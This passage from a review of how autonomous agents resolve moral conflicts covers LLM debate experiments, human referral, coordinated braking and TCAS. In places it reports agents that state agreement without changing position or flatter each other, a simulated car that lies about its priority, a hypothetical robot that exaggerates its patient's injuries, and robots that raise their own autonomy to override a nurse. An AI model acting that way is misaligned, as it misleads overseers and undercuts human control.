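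In *KITA AI*, by contrast, Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026) treat a failure to agree as a result worth reporting. Their system, intended for officials considering a public policy, lists the stakeholders and creates an agent for each one, with a demographic background and a set of values. The agents make proposals and object to them under strict rules. An objection must quote the argument it attacks, and an agent that leaves an objection unanswered concedes the point. The system maps the arguments and works out which proposals survive, much as the Jiminy Advisor does with norms. It then reports the reasons for each position and the position's likely effects, judged by several value systems.

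The team calls KITA AI a tool for supporting deliberation, "not a decision procedure", and gives no figures on how well it works. The team also notes that later steps cannot recover a voice missing from the original list. The hospital and the fire service could use a report of this kind when they write the rules that the robots at the corridor would still need. The report might show that they accept the same survival figures and disagree only about whether to save the most people or protect the worst off.

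### How discussion changes moral judgements

Discussion may move agents in a direction nobody intended, even when it ends in agreement. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models established moral dilemmas, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The groups were told to reach a consensus over six rounds. The agents rated how acceptable an action was, from 1 to 7, and gave a final private rating after the discussion. A higher rating meant that the agent was more willing to break a moral rule for a better overall result.

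Ratings were higher after group discussion, with an estimated effect of 0.31 on a log-odds scale, so the odds of a rating above any given point were about 1.4 times as high. The increase came from personal dilemmas, in which someone harms a person directly, for example by pushing one person to their death to save five. The effect in these dilemmas was 0.594, or about 1.8 times the odds. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that kills one person to save several. Pairs and groups of three did not differ significantly. All six models showed the shift, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three.

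In one published discussion, for example, two agents rated a parent's choice in a wartime dilemma. An enemy doctor orders the parent to hand over one of two children for a fatal experiment and will take both if the parent refuses. The first agent initially rated choosing a child at 2. The second stressed that the parent was under duress and gave a 3. The first then moved to 4 and the second to 5, and both eventually reached 6. In private, the first agent then gave a 7. A rating above 2 is easy to defend, but the later messages mostly repeated the same points and praised the other agent for making them, and neither agent argued the other side.

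Human groups also become more utilitarian when they discuss such cases. Keshmirian and colleagues cite research that attributes the human shift to greater sensitivity to consequences. The six models taken together showed a similar pattern, but individual models differed. Groups of GPT-4.1 agents became more willing to break a rule when doing so gave the best result. Groups of Llama 3.3 agents also became more accepting of some decisions with the worst overall results, which is contrary to utilitarianism.

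The paper also suggests that some groups became more impartial, giving strangers' interests the same weight as those of people close to them, but its figures for the individual models do not support this. On a standard questionnaire, no model was significantly more impartial in a group, and three were significantly less so. Five of the six were significantly more willing to harm someone as a means to a good end.

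Testing one agent does not predict what several copies of it will decide together, which is a practical problem even for people who would welcome a more utilitarian committee. The shift toward utilitarian decisions might be small in the corridor, where making the patient wait is closer to an impersonal harm. It could matter more if robot B had to push the patient's stretcher out of the way.

### Majorities and norm collapse

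Copies of one model might reinforce each other. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues instead used five different models from American and Chinese developers. Each model voted privately on 1,000 dilemmas like those on the Moral Machine website. If the vote was split, the models saw each other's votes and reasons and debated for up to five rounds.

The agents were unanimous in 36.4% of the dilemmas before debate and in 94.7% at the end. The team then compared the agents' choices with those of human visitors to Moral Machine, measuring how strongly each of nine attributes, such as age or the number of people at risk, affected each group's choices. The distance between models and humans is the average difference in these effects, so 0 would mean that they matched.

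| Attribute | Distance from human choices before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Humans or animals | 0.030 | 0.368 |
| Number of people | 0.064 | 0.258 |
| Age | 0.341 | 0.280 |
| Gender | 0.112 | 0.005 |
| Average of all nine attributes | 0.209 | 0.315 |

Debate replaced the models' graded preferences with simple rules such as "always save humans", an effect Todorov and colleagues call norm collapse. People strongly favour such rules but make exceptions to them. The models moved closer to human choices on age and gender, where they had disagreed more at the start.

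Models in the minority tended to switch to the majority's side. After controlling for the model, the type of dilemma and the length of the arguments, the odds of changing a vote were about 27 times as high for a model that started in the minority as for one that started in the majority. Some difference is reasonable, because a model outvoted four to one has more reason to reconsider than one of the four, but the majority could also be wrong. Qwen began closest to human choices, at a distance of 0.111. It changed its vote in 34.4% of the dilemmas, more than any other model, and ended at a distance of 0.320.

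The 0.209 figure comes from combining the models' first votes, which lets their individual biases partly cancel out. Scored separately, the five models had an average distance of 0.277 before debate and 0.313 after it, a much smaller change than for the combined votes, and two of them moved slightly closer to human choices. Most of the apparent damage therefore comes from the models becoming so similar during the debate that combining their votes no longer offset their biases.

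Todorov and colleagues acknowledge that human choices on a website are not a standard of moral truth, and they do not say that the later decisions were morally worse. Nobody has data on what Moral Machine's visitors would have chosen after a discussion.

Some experiments find that models mostly keep their initial answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had newer models debate 50 questions from international opinion surveys in groups of two or three. Their final choice matched their first in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons. The agents did not have to reach unanimity, and with neutral instructions they already reported strong agreement with most of the messages they answered. Because they often had little disagreement to resolve, the result doesn't show how they would behave when outnumbered.

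Qian also found that an agent can state agreement without changing its position. In some exchanges, an agent reported strong agreement with a partner that had just partly disagreed with it. The agent then always changed its answer if both agents were copies of one model, but did so only 55% of the time if they came from different developers. An "accept" vote therefore may not reflect a revised judgement.

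### What agreement among copies proves

People usually take agreement as evidence. If three doctors examine a patient separately and reach the same diagnosis, the patient has good reason to believe it. This works because the doctors' mistakes are at least partly independent.

Suppose a moral question has a right answer and a judge finds it 80% of the time. Three independent judges are all right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and all wrong with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. If there are only two possible answers and the three judges agree, their answer is right with probability 0.512 / 0.520, or about 98%. Three judges that always make the same mistakes also always agree, but their answer is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single judge's.

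Copies of a language model can give different answers because programs usually pick each word partly at random. Asking several copies can therefore catch an occasional slip, but not an error that comes from the model's training, because every copy has it. Discussion may make their answers worse. Keshmirian and colleagues found that copies that discuss a dilemma shift together towards accepting more harm than they would alone.

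If the hospital and the fire service bought their agents from the same company, both agents might recommend "B first". The two organisations might take this for agreement between a medical view and a firefighting view, when it could be one model's opinion stated twice. Giving the agents different personas does not remove the problem, because an agent told to argue for the patient still relies on the same training when it decides which arguments are good.

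Agreement among copies of one model mainly shows that the model is consistent, but it can still help agents coordinate. Two robots that reach the same answer will not block the corridor, whether or not the answer is right. Disagreement among copies is also useful, because it is a sign that the model's answer is unstable.

### Varied models and recorded dissent

Designers could use models from different developers instead of copies of the same model, and keep a record of which agents disagreed. Some evidence supports both parts of this proposal.

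Qian compared pairs of identical models with mixed pairs, whose models came from different developers. When instructed to challenge each other, mixed pairs reported partial disagreement in 43.7% of their replies, compared with 12.0% for identical pairs. With neutral instructions, the figures were 21.0% and 12.3%. The additional disagreement in mixed pairs led to few changes of position.

The Moral Machine experiment gives a clearer reason to use varied models. Before the debate, the combined votes of five different models were closer to human choices than the individual models were on average (0.209 against 0.277). Qwen alone was closer still, but a designer without the human data would not have known to pick it. Debate removed the benefit of combining independent votes, which suggests that designers should collect votes before any discussion and keep them afterwards.

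Models from different developers may not judge independently, because they learn from many of the same texts and may share the same blind spots. If five models all favour the same simple rule, they will agree on it from the start, and there will be no recorded dissent to indicate a problem.

Recorded dissent is informative only if it is genuine. When two copies of one model were told to challenge each other, strong agreement fell from 87.3% of replies to 16.7%, yet the copies' final answers seldom differed from their first. An agent told to object will usually find an objection. This can bring out an argument the others have missed, and Keshmirian and colleagues propose dissenting voices as a way to stop groups from reinforcing themselves. But such an objection is little evidence of how doubtful the decision is. The record should therefore include each agent's instructions, first vote and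 reasons.

None of these experiments tested whether people make better decisions when they can see the dissent. Seeing it would at least give them information that is missing from a final consensus. Suppose five unrelated models judged the corridor separately and split three to two in favour of B, then debated and agreed unanimously. The hospital and the fire service would learn more from the initial split, because it shows that a difference of 0.2 expected survivors does not settle the question.

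## Referring the decision to a human, and who answers for it

If five models split three to two over who should use the corridor first, the robots could ask a person to decide. This may look like the safe choice, since a person can take responsibility in a way that a program cannot. But a referral is also a procedure, with five steps that can each go wrong:

1. Detect that the agents cannot settle the matter, for example because a vote has tied or a negotiation has run out of offers.
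2. Choose whom to ask.
3. Present the options and the relevant facts.
4. Wait for the answer.
5. Act on the answer, or on a fallback rule if none comes.

A conflict that nobody planned for is harder to detect than a tie. *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution* (2025) outlines how an agent might deal with such a conflict. The agent first recognises that the conflict is new, then assesses its type and looks for more information that might be relevant. After that, it compares possible actions and chooses one. An agent that refers the choice to a person still needs the earlier steps, because it has to notice a problem before it can ask about it.

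How the choice is presented to the supervisor also matters. In the corridor example, "B first saves 0.2 more people on average" and "B first cuts the patient's chance from 0.9 to 0.2" are both true, but a hurried supervisor who saw only one of them might choose differently depending on which it was.

### A car that refers its dilemmas

In an undergraduate thesis at Brazil's Federal University of Technology – Paraná, *Implementação de agentes éticos na resolução de conflitos envolvendo veículos autônomos*, Yamazaki (2026) built a referral system for a simulated car at a junction. The system extends the scoring design by Alves and colleagues. A driving agent controls the car, an ethical agent recommends actions, and a third agent represents a human supervisor. The scores draw on 20 rules from Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel appointed by the transport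 minister.

The ethical agent scores braking, swerving and continuing. If a pedestrian is crossing while the car has a green light, braking scores 9: 10 for protecting the pedestrian, minus 1 for wear and discomfort. Continuing scores −1, because the 9 points for obeying the signal do not make up for hitting someone. The agent refers the decision in two situations:

- The two highest scores differ by less than 0.01, which the system treats as a dilemma.
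- The gap between them is below a threshold for that type of conflict. The threshold is 0.5 for an obstacle, 1 for a pedestrian and 4 for a pedestrian in a school zone.

Otherwise, it sends the driving agent a recommendation, which the agent checks against its own observations. Yamazaki tested six situations, all with a green light.

| Situation | Brake | Swerve | Continue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
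| Pedestrian | 9 | 6 | −1 | Car brakes |
| Pedestrian in a school zone | 9 | 6 | −1 | Supervisor chooses braking |
| Pedestrian, with a vehicle close behind | 10 | 6 | 10 | Supervisor chooses braking |
| Vehicle in the way | 7 | 5 | 4 | Car brakes |
| Obstacle | 6 | 6.5 | −1 | Car swerves |
| Obstacle, with a vehicle alongside | 6 | 6.5 | −1 | Driving agent refuses to swerve, then brakes |

The triggers worked as designed, but a script that always brakes for pedestrians stood in for the human. The tests therefore show that the agents can pass a decision to a supervisor and carry out the reply, but not whether a person would reply sensibly or in time. The system sets no deadline for the reply.

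A bigger problem is that the car slows to a stop while it waits, and in the third situation stopping is one of the two options in dispute. The programmer has, in effect, made the choice before the supervisor sees it. By the time the supervisor replied "continue", the vehicle behind might already have hit the car.

The programmer also created the tie between continuing and braking. Braking at a green light normally loses one point, but a separate formula for this situation omits that deduction. If the deduction applied, continuing would score 10 and braking 9, and the system would no longer detect a dilemma.

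The last situation shows why a second check is useful. The ethical agent recommended swerving although there was a vehicle alongside, and the driving agent refused. However, the driving agent does not check the supervisor's instructions, so it would swerve if the human supervisor mistakenly told it to.

### Supervisors who are late, partial or badly informed

Yamazaki's system has one car and one supervisor. In the corridor, robot A would probably call a doctor at the hospital and robot B a fire commander. If each supervisor told their own robot to go first, the robots would still block each other. The two supervisors could talk, but that would take time the people in the building may not have.

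The organisations could agree in advance on one supervisor, such as the commander at the scene. That would prevent contradictory orders, but the commander would probably come from the fire service, and the hospital might doubt that the commander would consider its patient's interests fairly. A supervisor from neither organisation would be more impartial but might know less about fires or injuries.

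Any supervisor would also depend on the robots' figures, so the exaggerated report that made "A first" look better under the expected total could mislead a person just as easily. A video link to the patient might help, though a doctor could hardly estimate a chance of survival from a few seconds of it.

Referring more cases doesn't necessarily give people more control, because a supervisor who looks after many robots has less time for each question. Yamazaki keeps the margin that counts as a dilemma small, partly to avoid overloading the supervisor, but the higher threshold in school zones increases the supervisor's workload. In the school-zone case, the supervisor had little to add because braking already led by three points.

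### The case for leaving such choices to people

One could object that only people can legitimately choose between lives, even when asking them is inconvenient. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving makes a version of this argument in its eighth rule. It says that a choice between one life and another depends on the particular situation, including people's unpredictable behaviour, so nobody can program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. The commission concludes that a technical system cannot replace the judgement of a responsible driver.

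The Commission supports this with a legal point. A driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several acts unlawfully, but is not necessarily culpable. Courts make such judgements afterwards, taking the special circumstances into account, and the Commission doubts that anyone can readily turn them into general rules beforehand. This is a serious objection to programmed choices, because a company that spent a year writing the software cannot plead panic as a driver with half a second to react can.

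The Commission's original rules require designers to make abrupt handovers to the driver virtually unnecessary, and in an emergency the vehicle must reach a "safe condition" without human help. The Commission did not conclude that cars should refer dilemmas to people at the last moment. Yamazaki summarises the code as requiring human intervention in genuine dilemmas and a transfer of control to the driver in emergencies, but the second requirement is almost the reverse of what the original rules require.

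This leaves a gap, because the Commission distrusts programmed choices but also doesn't want a car to depend on a sudden human one. Its main answer is prevention, through better brakes, cautious driving and restrictions on where automated cars may operate. It also rules in advance that software may not distinguish between victims by age or gender, and that parties who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. The second rule arguably settles Yamazaki's dilemma in favour of the pedestrian, but it doesn't help in the corridor, where none of the four people created the danger.

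The objection is therefore stronger against choices that no person has approved than against machines that carry out a choice people have already made.

### Making the choice in advance

Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) take this middle position in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*. They propose that people make the moral choice beforehand and the agent only carries it out. They divide the work using a decision ladder, a diagram engineers use to break a decision into stages. The agent climbs one side by noticing an alert, gathering information and working out what is happening. At the top, people compare the options with their goals and decide which goal comes first. The agent then descends the other side by turning that decision into tasks and carrying them out.

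Their example, like that of Baldi and colleagues, is a care robot whose user refuses medicine. People with relevant experience, such as doctors, carers and patients, write rules of the form "when A then B unless C", where C is an exception. The example has four:

- If the medicine is critical and urgent, give it and call for support immediately.
- If it is critical but less urgent, stand off for two hours before doing so.
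- If it is not critical, do not give it, and count the refusal.
- If the user has refused non-critical medicine ten times, call for support and reset the count.

The fourth rule includes a referral that can wait. Under the first rule, the robot calls for support without waiting for permission. This suits a medicine that the user needs at once, but it means that people have decided in advance to override a refusal. Many doctors would object to this if the user understood the risk. Townsend and colleagues do not claim that the choices in their rules are morally correct.

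The example also shows how a choice can change when it is translated into software. The second rule requires the robot to wait two hours, but its formal-language version requires the robot to act within two hours. A robot following the formal version could give the medicine after five minutes. The people who approved the rule would need to check the program's behaviour as well as the rule's wording.

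The hospital and the fire service could write a rule for the corridor: "When both robots need the corridor, send the larger group first, unless waiting would reduce the survival chance of someone in the smaller group by more than 0.5." Waiting would reduce the patient's chance by 0.7, so A would go first. The two organisations would still have to agree on the 0.5 limit, but they could do so before an emergency.

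To make such talks fairer, Townsend and colleagues ask people to choose as if they did not know whose place they would occupy, behind what Rawls called the veil of ignorance. They report experimental evidence that this encourages people to favour the worst off. The veil does not settle the corridor case, because people can still disagree about risk once self-interest is removed. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the four people would have a 0.45 chance of survival if A went first and 0.5 if B did. That favours B, but someone mainly concerned about ending up worst off would choose A.

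Townsend and colleagues have not yet collected rules from real stakeholders, and they acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee that people will think of every exception. Cases outside the agreed rules would still need to be referred to a human, as would cases outside the limits that Rakow and colleagues propose for a vehicle's choices between values. Someone therefore has to be available when such a case arises.

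### Examining a group's decision

Even with rules agreed in advance, a group of agents can produce an outcome that none of them chose. Frasheri, Struhar and colleagues (2022), in *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making*, propose the Caesar framework for examining such decisions. They named it after Julius Caesar, whose killing by a group of senators raises two questions: whether the group's decision was ethical, and who was accountable for it. The framework lists five ethical aspects:

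- Trust: the belief that another agent will do what it says.
- Security: the ability to deal with deliberate threats.
- Safety: freedom from unacceptable risk.
- Integrity: assurance that information is accurate and intact.
- Privacy: protection of users' personal information.

Each agent checks incoming requests in three layers. Suppose somebody tells a care-home robot to increase a patient's dose. The first layer compares the request with the robot's ethical rules and rejects a harmful dose. If the dose is within permitted limits, the second layer checks the security, safety and privacy settings, including whether the sender has the authority to change the dose. The third layer calculates how much to trust the sender, using past dealings and the results of the first two checks. The robot then decides whether to accept the request.

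These checks apply to people too, so a robot can refuse a nurse's order. If a request fails and the robot has a fixed level of autonomy, the process may halt until an eligible supervisor arrives. Other robots may be able to raise their own level of autonomy and handle the problem themselves. But halting could leave a patient without medicine, and a robot that raises its own autonomy could override a nurse who was right.

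Frasheri and colleagues also simulated five cars at a junction where the traffic light turns green for any car that claims priority, as an ambulance would. They ran each of four scenarios 800 times. A car that lied about its priority arrived sooner on average and delayed the others, including a car with real priority. The simulation shows why trust and integrity matter, but it doesn't test Caesar's remedy, because the team had not implemented the trust calculation or the security settings.

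The framework doesn't cover how agents with conflicting views should reach agreement, and Frasheri and colleagues leave open which patients should get scarce medicine. The corridor robots could be honest, secure and careful with private data, and still disagree about who goes first.

### Who answers for the result

Caesar contributes to accountability mainly by letting each agent store the output of its layers, so that investigators can break a group decision down into individual ones and see why each agent acted as it did. If B gave way because A had exaggerated its patient's injuries, investigators could find the false report in the record. Digital signatures would stop A from denying that it sent the message. Keeping these records takes storage and processing time, and requires everyone involved to give up some privacy.

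If both robots were honest and followed their rules, the record would show no fault in either. Blaming whichever robot could have prevented the outcome may not work either, because neither controlled the order alone. Investigators would have to look at the rules and the people who approved them. Frasheri and colleagues accept that Caesar is an "enabler" of accountability and not a general solution.

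People disagree about whether agents themselves should be accountable. Opponents fear that developers would use the agents as scapegoats. Supporters reply that agents can learn to behave in ways that no developer could predict. One proposal would have an autonomous train pay for its own insurance out of its earnings. The insurance could compensate injured passengers, but people would still have to explain why the train was on the track and decide whether to change its software.

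The German Commission instead shifts accountability from the driver to manufacturers, operators and the bodies that decide on infrastructure, policy and law. It also wants a stored record of who was in control, especially during a handover. That record would help investigators but could also mislead them, because a person can have formal control without a real chance to use it. If the fire commander had only three seconds to answer a message about the corridor, the log would still show a human decision, but the people who designed the time limit should also have to answer for that decision.

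## Emergencies: little time, poor information and lost contact

Three seconds is too short for a fire commander to make a real choice, but waiting longer also means more deaths. Suppose that each minute the rescue robots spend deciding lowers each of the four people's chance of survival by 0.05. A one-minute delay then reduces the expected number of survivors by 4 × 0.05 = 0.2, which equals the difference between sending A first and sending B first. Sending B first after a one-minute discussion therefore gives 1.8 expected survivors, the same as sending A first immediately.

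More deliberation is worthwhile only while the expected gain from a better choice exceeds the loss from waiting. Let p be the probability that t more minutes will improve the choice, g the average gain if they do, n the number of people at risk, and c the survival chance each person loses per minute. The agents should continue only if

p · g > n · c · t

If the robots are about to send A first, g and n · c are both 0.2, so the condition becomes p > t. A half-minute discussion is then worth having only if it has a better than even chance of changing the order, and a ten-second discussion only if the chance is better than one in six. Very quick methods easily pass this test, since a negotiation as short as RobEthiChor's average of 0.672 seconds would reduce the expected number of survivors by only about 0.002.

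Discussion is least worthwhile when the options are close, though close choices tend to be discussed longest. If ten people were trapped instead of three, the two orders would differ by 2.3 expected survivors and each minute of discussion would reduce expected survivors by 0.55, so the robots could spend about four minutes finding the right order. The limit also depends on the formula. Under maximin, the orders differ by 0.1 in the worst-off person's chance of survival and each minute lowers that chance by 0.05, which allows two minutes. Robots that disagree about the formula may therefore disagree about when to stop talking. Since nobody can calculate p during a fire, designers would have to estimate it from simulations and set a deadline in advance.

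### Three cars that brake together

Cars have much less time. *Ethical V2X* (Sidorenko, Thunberg and Vinel, 2023) proposes a way for automated cars to coordinate their braking by radio, using vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication.

Three cars are driving in a line when the first brakes as hard as it can for an obstacle. The last car also brakes as hard as it can, but the middle car can choose how hard to brake. If it brakes too gently, it hits the car in front, and if it brakes too hard, the car behind hits it. It needs three kinds of information from the other cars:

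- Their positions and speeds, which all the cars broadcast continually.
- Their masses, maximum braking and assigned "importance", which rarely change, so the cars can send them less often.
- The times at which they start braking. The first car includes its time in a warning that it keeps repeating. The last car tells the middle car beforehand how long after the warning it will start.

The agreed delay gives the warning time to arrive even if the first attempt fails. The team calculated that if messages were sent every 100 milliseconds, the delays would be about 140 milliseconds for the middle car and 160 for the last, with a 1% chance that the plan would fail. A car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) travels 3.2 metres in 160 milliseconds.

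The team's numerical example uses longer delays, of 0.5 and 0.8 seconds. The cars travel at 20, 18 and 20 m/s, with gaps of 12 and 10 metres, and their maximum decelerations are 6, 7 and 6 m/s². The middle car's best choice follows from the stopping distances:

1. The first car stops after 33.3 metres. The middle car starts 12 metres behind it, so it has 45.3 metres in which to stop.
2. The middle car covers 9 metres before it brakes, which leaves 36.3. To stop in that distance, it has to decelerate at 4.46 m/s² or more.
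3. The last car needs 49.3 metres and starts 10 metres behind the middle car. The middle car therefore has to travel at least 39.3 metres to stay clear of it, which means decelerating at 5.34 m/s² or less.

The middle car avoids both collisions if it decelerates at any rate between 4.46 and 5.34. If it brakes at its maximum of 7, as a car acting alone might, the last car hits it.

With gaps of 5 and 7 metres, the middle car crashes whatever it does. The last car escapes if the middle car decelerates at less than 4.14 m/s², and the first car escapes if it decelerates at more than 6.62. At any value in between, all three cars crash. To compare these outcomes, the team estimates the harm to each car in a collision. For car 1, when car 2 runs into it, the harm is

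H₁ = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) · Δv

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and Δv is the difference in speed at impact. If a three-tonne van hits a one-tonne car at a relative speed of 8 m/s, the harm is 6 for the car and 2 for the van. The middle car can then choose the deceleration with the lowest total harm, after multiplying each car's harm by its importance.

This formula doesn't count people, so a full minibus scores the same as an empty one of equal mass unless somebody assigns it a higher importance. In Halmstad University's *Solving traffic challenges with communicating cars* (2024), Sidorenko describes cars with different numbers of passengers cooperating to save the most people, which would require giving fuller cars a higher importance. The team leaves the choice of importance values to others, and owners could exaggerate the importance of their own cars.

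### When a warning arrives late

Sidorenko, Thunberg and Vinel (2024), in *Cooperation for Ethical Autonomous Driving*, compared this coordinated braking with normal braking. In normal braking, each following car brakes as hard as it can as soon as it receives a warning. The cars follow the coordinated plan if both warnings arrive by the agreed times, and brake normally if both are late.

The danger arises when only one warning is late. If the last car's warning is late, the middle car brakes gently without any information that the car behind has not started braking. If the middle car's warning is late, that car brakes hard as soon as the warning arrives, while the last car may still be waiting for its agreed time to brake. Either case could be worse than having no plan. The team therefore calculates the plan's risk, or expected harm, and the cars should use the plan only if this risk is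 no higher than that of normal braking.

The paper illustrates the method with three simulated examples, without giving their speeds or gaps.

| Example | Measure | Normal braking | Coordinated braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance of no accident | Over 80% | Up to 100% |
| 2 | Chance of no accident | About 15% | 94% |
| 2 | Risk (expected harm) | 2.66 | 0.18 |
| 3 | Chance of no accident | 1.8% | 0% |
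| 3 | Chance that harm is no more than 2 | 1.8% | 88.7% |

In the third example, the plan gives up a small chance of avoiding a crash in exchange for a large chance of a mild crash. Most passengers would probably accept that, but a designer who only maximised the chance of avoiding a crash would reject it.

In a follow-up, *How to Brake?*, Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025) trained a program to vary the middle car's braking from moment to moment. The car predicts the harm from the learned plan and from the best constant deceleration, and uses the option with the lower predicted harm. The team simulated 10,000 emergencies with gaps of 5 to 10 metres and speeds of 18 to 22 m/s.

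| Middle car's strategy | Emergencies with a collision | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum braking | 93.9% | 33.6 |
| Best constant deceleration | 85.2% | 9.9 |
| Learned braking with fallback | 59–60% | 5.6–5.7 |

These harm figures use the square of the relative speed, so they cannot be compared with the earlier ones. Better braking made crashes much milder, but more than half of the emergencies still ended in a crash.

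The fallback was most useful when the learned program was poor. In 5,000 further runs with a half-trained program, average harm was 12.2 with the program alone, worse than the 9.9 from constant braking. Adding the fallback reduced average harm to 7.4. But the fallback can only reject a bad plan if the car predicts harm correctly. All these tests assume the cars stay in line and know each other's braking ability, which could be hard to guarantee on an icy road.

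### When agents see different scenes

Honest agents that use the same formula can still disagree if their sensors give them different information. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) defines risk in terms of a vehicle's limited knowledge of its surroundings and concludes that automated vehicles must consider each road user's perspective on risk.

Suppose both rescue robots maximise expected survivors. Robot B estimates that its three people each have a 0.6 chance of survival if it goes first. Robot A has seen thicker smoke and estimates 0.5. Robot B expects 2.0 survivors if B goes first, while robot A expects 0.2 + 3 × 0.5 = 1.7. Both expect 1.8 if A goes first, so each concludes that it should enter first, and they block the corridor.

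A suitable fallback would depend only on facts both robots can confirm, such as how many people each is rescuing. They could agree to send the larger group first whenever their estimates disagree about which group should go first. If robot A's estimate were right, this would mean 0.1 fewer expected survivors, which is much better than a blocked corridor.

A car that is unsure what it has detected could assume the more dangerous possibility, for example that a shadow is a pedestrian. This protects the pedestrian if there is one. If there isn't, the car brakes unnecessarily, and hard braking in a line of cars can cause a crash.

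### When messages are lost or false

A fallback for lost contact must work without messages and give the two agents different roles, so that they do not both wait or both enter. The hospital and the fire service could agree in advance that robot B enters and robot A waits.

If robot B has broken down, robot A then waits unnecessarily. Even with a 30-second limit, the wait would reduce the expected number of survivors by 0.1 before robot A moved, and robot A might still meet a slow robot B in the corridor. Having each robot confirm every message doesn't fully solve this, because the robot that sends the last confirmation cannot verify that it arrived.

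False messages need a different fallback. Hussein's (2023) thesis on vehicles that drive in close formation describes how incorrect or conflicting messages threaten the group's ability to agree. *Application of Consensus Protocols to Vehicular Communications Scenarios* (Tavares, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) studies protocols that help vehicles agree on a manoeuvre. One type relies on a majority vote, and another also lets vehicles veto manoeuvres that need everyone's consent. The majority type builds on a standard protocol that needs at least four participants to tolerate a single faulty one, so two robots at a corridor could not use it.

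Such protocols also cannot show that a claim is true. If robot A exaggerated its patient's injuries, a hundred machines could still agree on exactly what it had reported. The safest fallback is to ignore any claim that an independent sensor cannot confirm, but checking takes time, and agents will sometimes ignore a true warning. The 2025 survey *Cooperative Safety Intelligence in V2X-Enabled Transportation* identifies timing and trust as limits on whether vehicles can use shared predictions of danger.

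### When sensible rules clash

In a hypothetical case, two cars are driving in the outer lanes of a three-lane road, with the middle lane empty between them. Lorries in front of both cars stop suddenly. Each car's program correctly works out that the middle lane is clear and that swerving into it is safer than braking, so both cars swerve and hit each other.

One fallback is to brake in lane unless the other car has confirmed that it will leave the gap free. This prevents the side collision, but a car may hit a lorry that it could have avoided. Cars that can communicate in time can do better. *Decentralised Cooperative Collision Avoidance with Reference-Free Model Predictive Control* (2019) describes one car swerving early so that another has room to avoid an obstacle.

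TCAS, an airborne collision avoidance system, already assigns such complementary roles. It tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. If both aircraft have it, one should climb and the other descend. According to slides from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the two units coordinate through a data link and repeat their calculations every second. Each aircraft has a numerical address, and the one with the lower address controls the choice. This rule is arbitrary, but it prevents both aircraft from choosing the same direction. It is also less troubling than using the rescue robots' names to break a tie, because both aircraft benefit from avoiding the collision.

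Fallbacks can clash, as happened in San Francisco during a power cut on December 20, 2025. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's driverless cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. The cars treat dark signals as four-way stops, but sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. A surge of requests created a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also disrupted mobile networks, and raises the prospect of hundreds of stopped robotaxis during an earthquake or fire.

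Stopping to ask is sensible for one car, but some of the stopped cars blocked other robotaxis. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator treats every car as independent. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park so it could return them to depots in waves. Waymo later began updating its cars to give them more information about regional power cuts. Designers should therefore test what happens when every agent uses the fallback at once.

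### Preparing the decision

People can do the slow moral reasoning before an emergency by agreeing on rules, but the rules have to match across agents. *Ethical decision system for autonomous vehicles in unavoidable accident scenarios* (Millan Blanquel, 2021) gave a simulated car five ethical settings, each with its own ranking of eight concerns. In one scene, the utilitarian setting kept the car going straight, while the altruist setting turned it left to protect pedestrians, which put its passengers at greater risk. If owners could choose their own settings, nearby cars could not predict which way a car would turn unless it broadcast its setting.

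Designers can also calculate choices beforehand. If the survival figures in the corridor example are typical, sending B first raises each trapped person's chance of survival by 0.3 and lowers the patient's by 0.7. The expected number of survivors is therefore higher with B first if at least three people are trapped, and with A first if there are one or two. The robots could store this rule and would only need to check whether at least three people are trapped, but the rule may be wrong when the real chances are unusual.

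A named coordinator can prevent each agent from acting on its own answer. Cui, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vehicle-Infrastructure Multi-layer Cooperative Decision-making Framework*, simulated vehicles and roadside equipment cooperating at junctions without traffic lights. Their system simplified negotiations by grouping vehicles according to how much they affected each other before deciding which would pass first. In the corridor, the building's fire-control computer could assign the order. The robots would still need a rule for when the computer fails or when only one of them receives its messages.

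Once the agents have chosen, they need a commitment rule so that they do not keep switching, as Winfield's robot did between two rescues. An agent could switch only if

U(new) − U(current) > cost of switching + safety margin

Suppose robot B has been in the corridor for half a minute when new information favours sending robot A first. Backing out takes another half-minute, so robot A would start a minute late, reducing the expected number of survivors by 0.2. Robot B should turn back only if "A first" now looks better by more than 0.2 expected survivors, plus a margin for mistakes.

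But a commitment that agents can never break is also dangerous. The FAA's TCAS booklet says version 7.1 improved the system's ability to reverse an instruction when two aircraft are climbing or descending together. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that this can happen if one pilot goes against the instruction, or if an aircraft without the system moves in a way that makes the instruction ineffective. A commitment rule therefore has to specify what evidence is enough to break the commitment and which agent may break it.

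### The methods compared

| Method | Information needed | Time needed | If contact is lost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked rules | Facts that match the rules' conditions | Very little for a short list | Still works if the agents have the same rules and facts | Two organisations' rules give opposite orders |
| Arguments between rule systems | Every party's norms and an agreed set of facts | Can grow exponentially with the number of norms | Agents with different facts may reach different conclusions | A tie produces no recommendation |
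| Calculated outcomes | Chances and harms for everyone affected | Short for two agents, much longer for many | Each agent relies on its own estimates | A small error or a lie reverses the choice |
| Rules combined with utility | Rules, chances and harms | Similar to calculated outcomes | Each agent keeps its limits but may choose an incompatible action | Every option breaks a rule |
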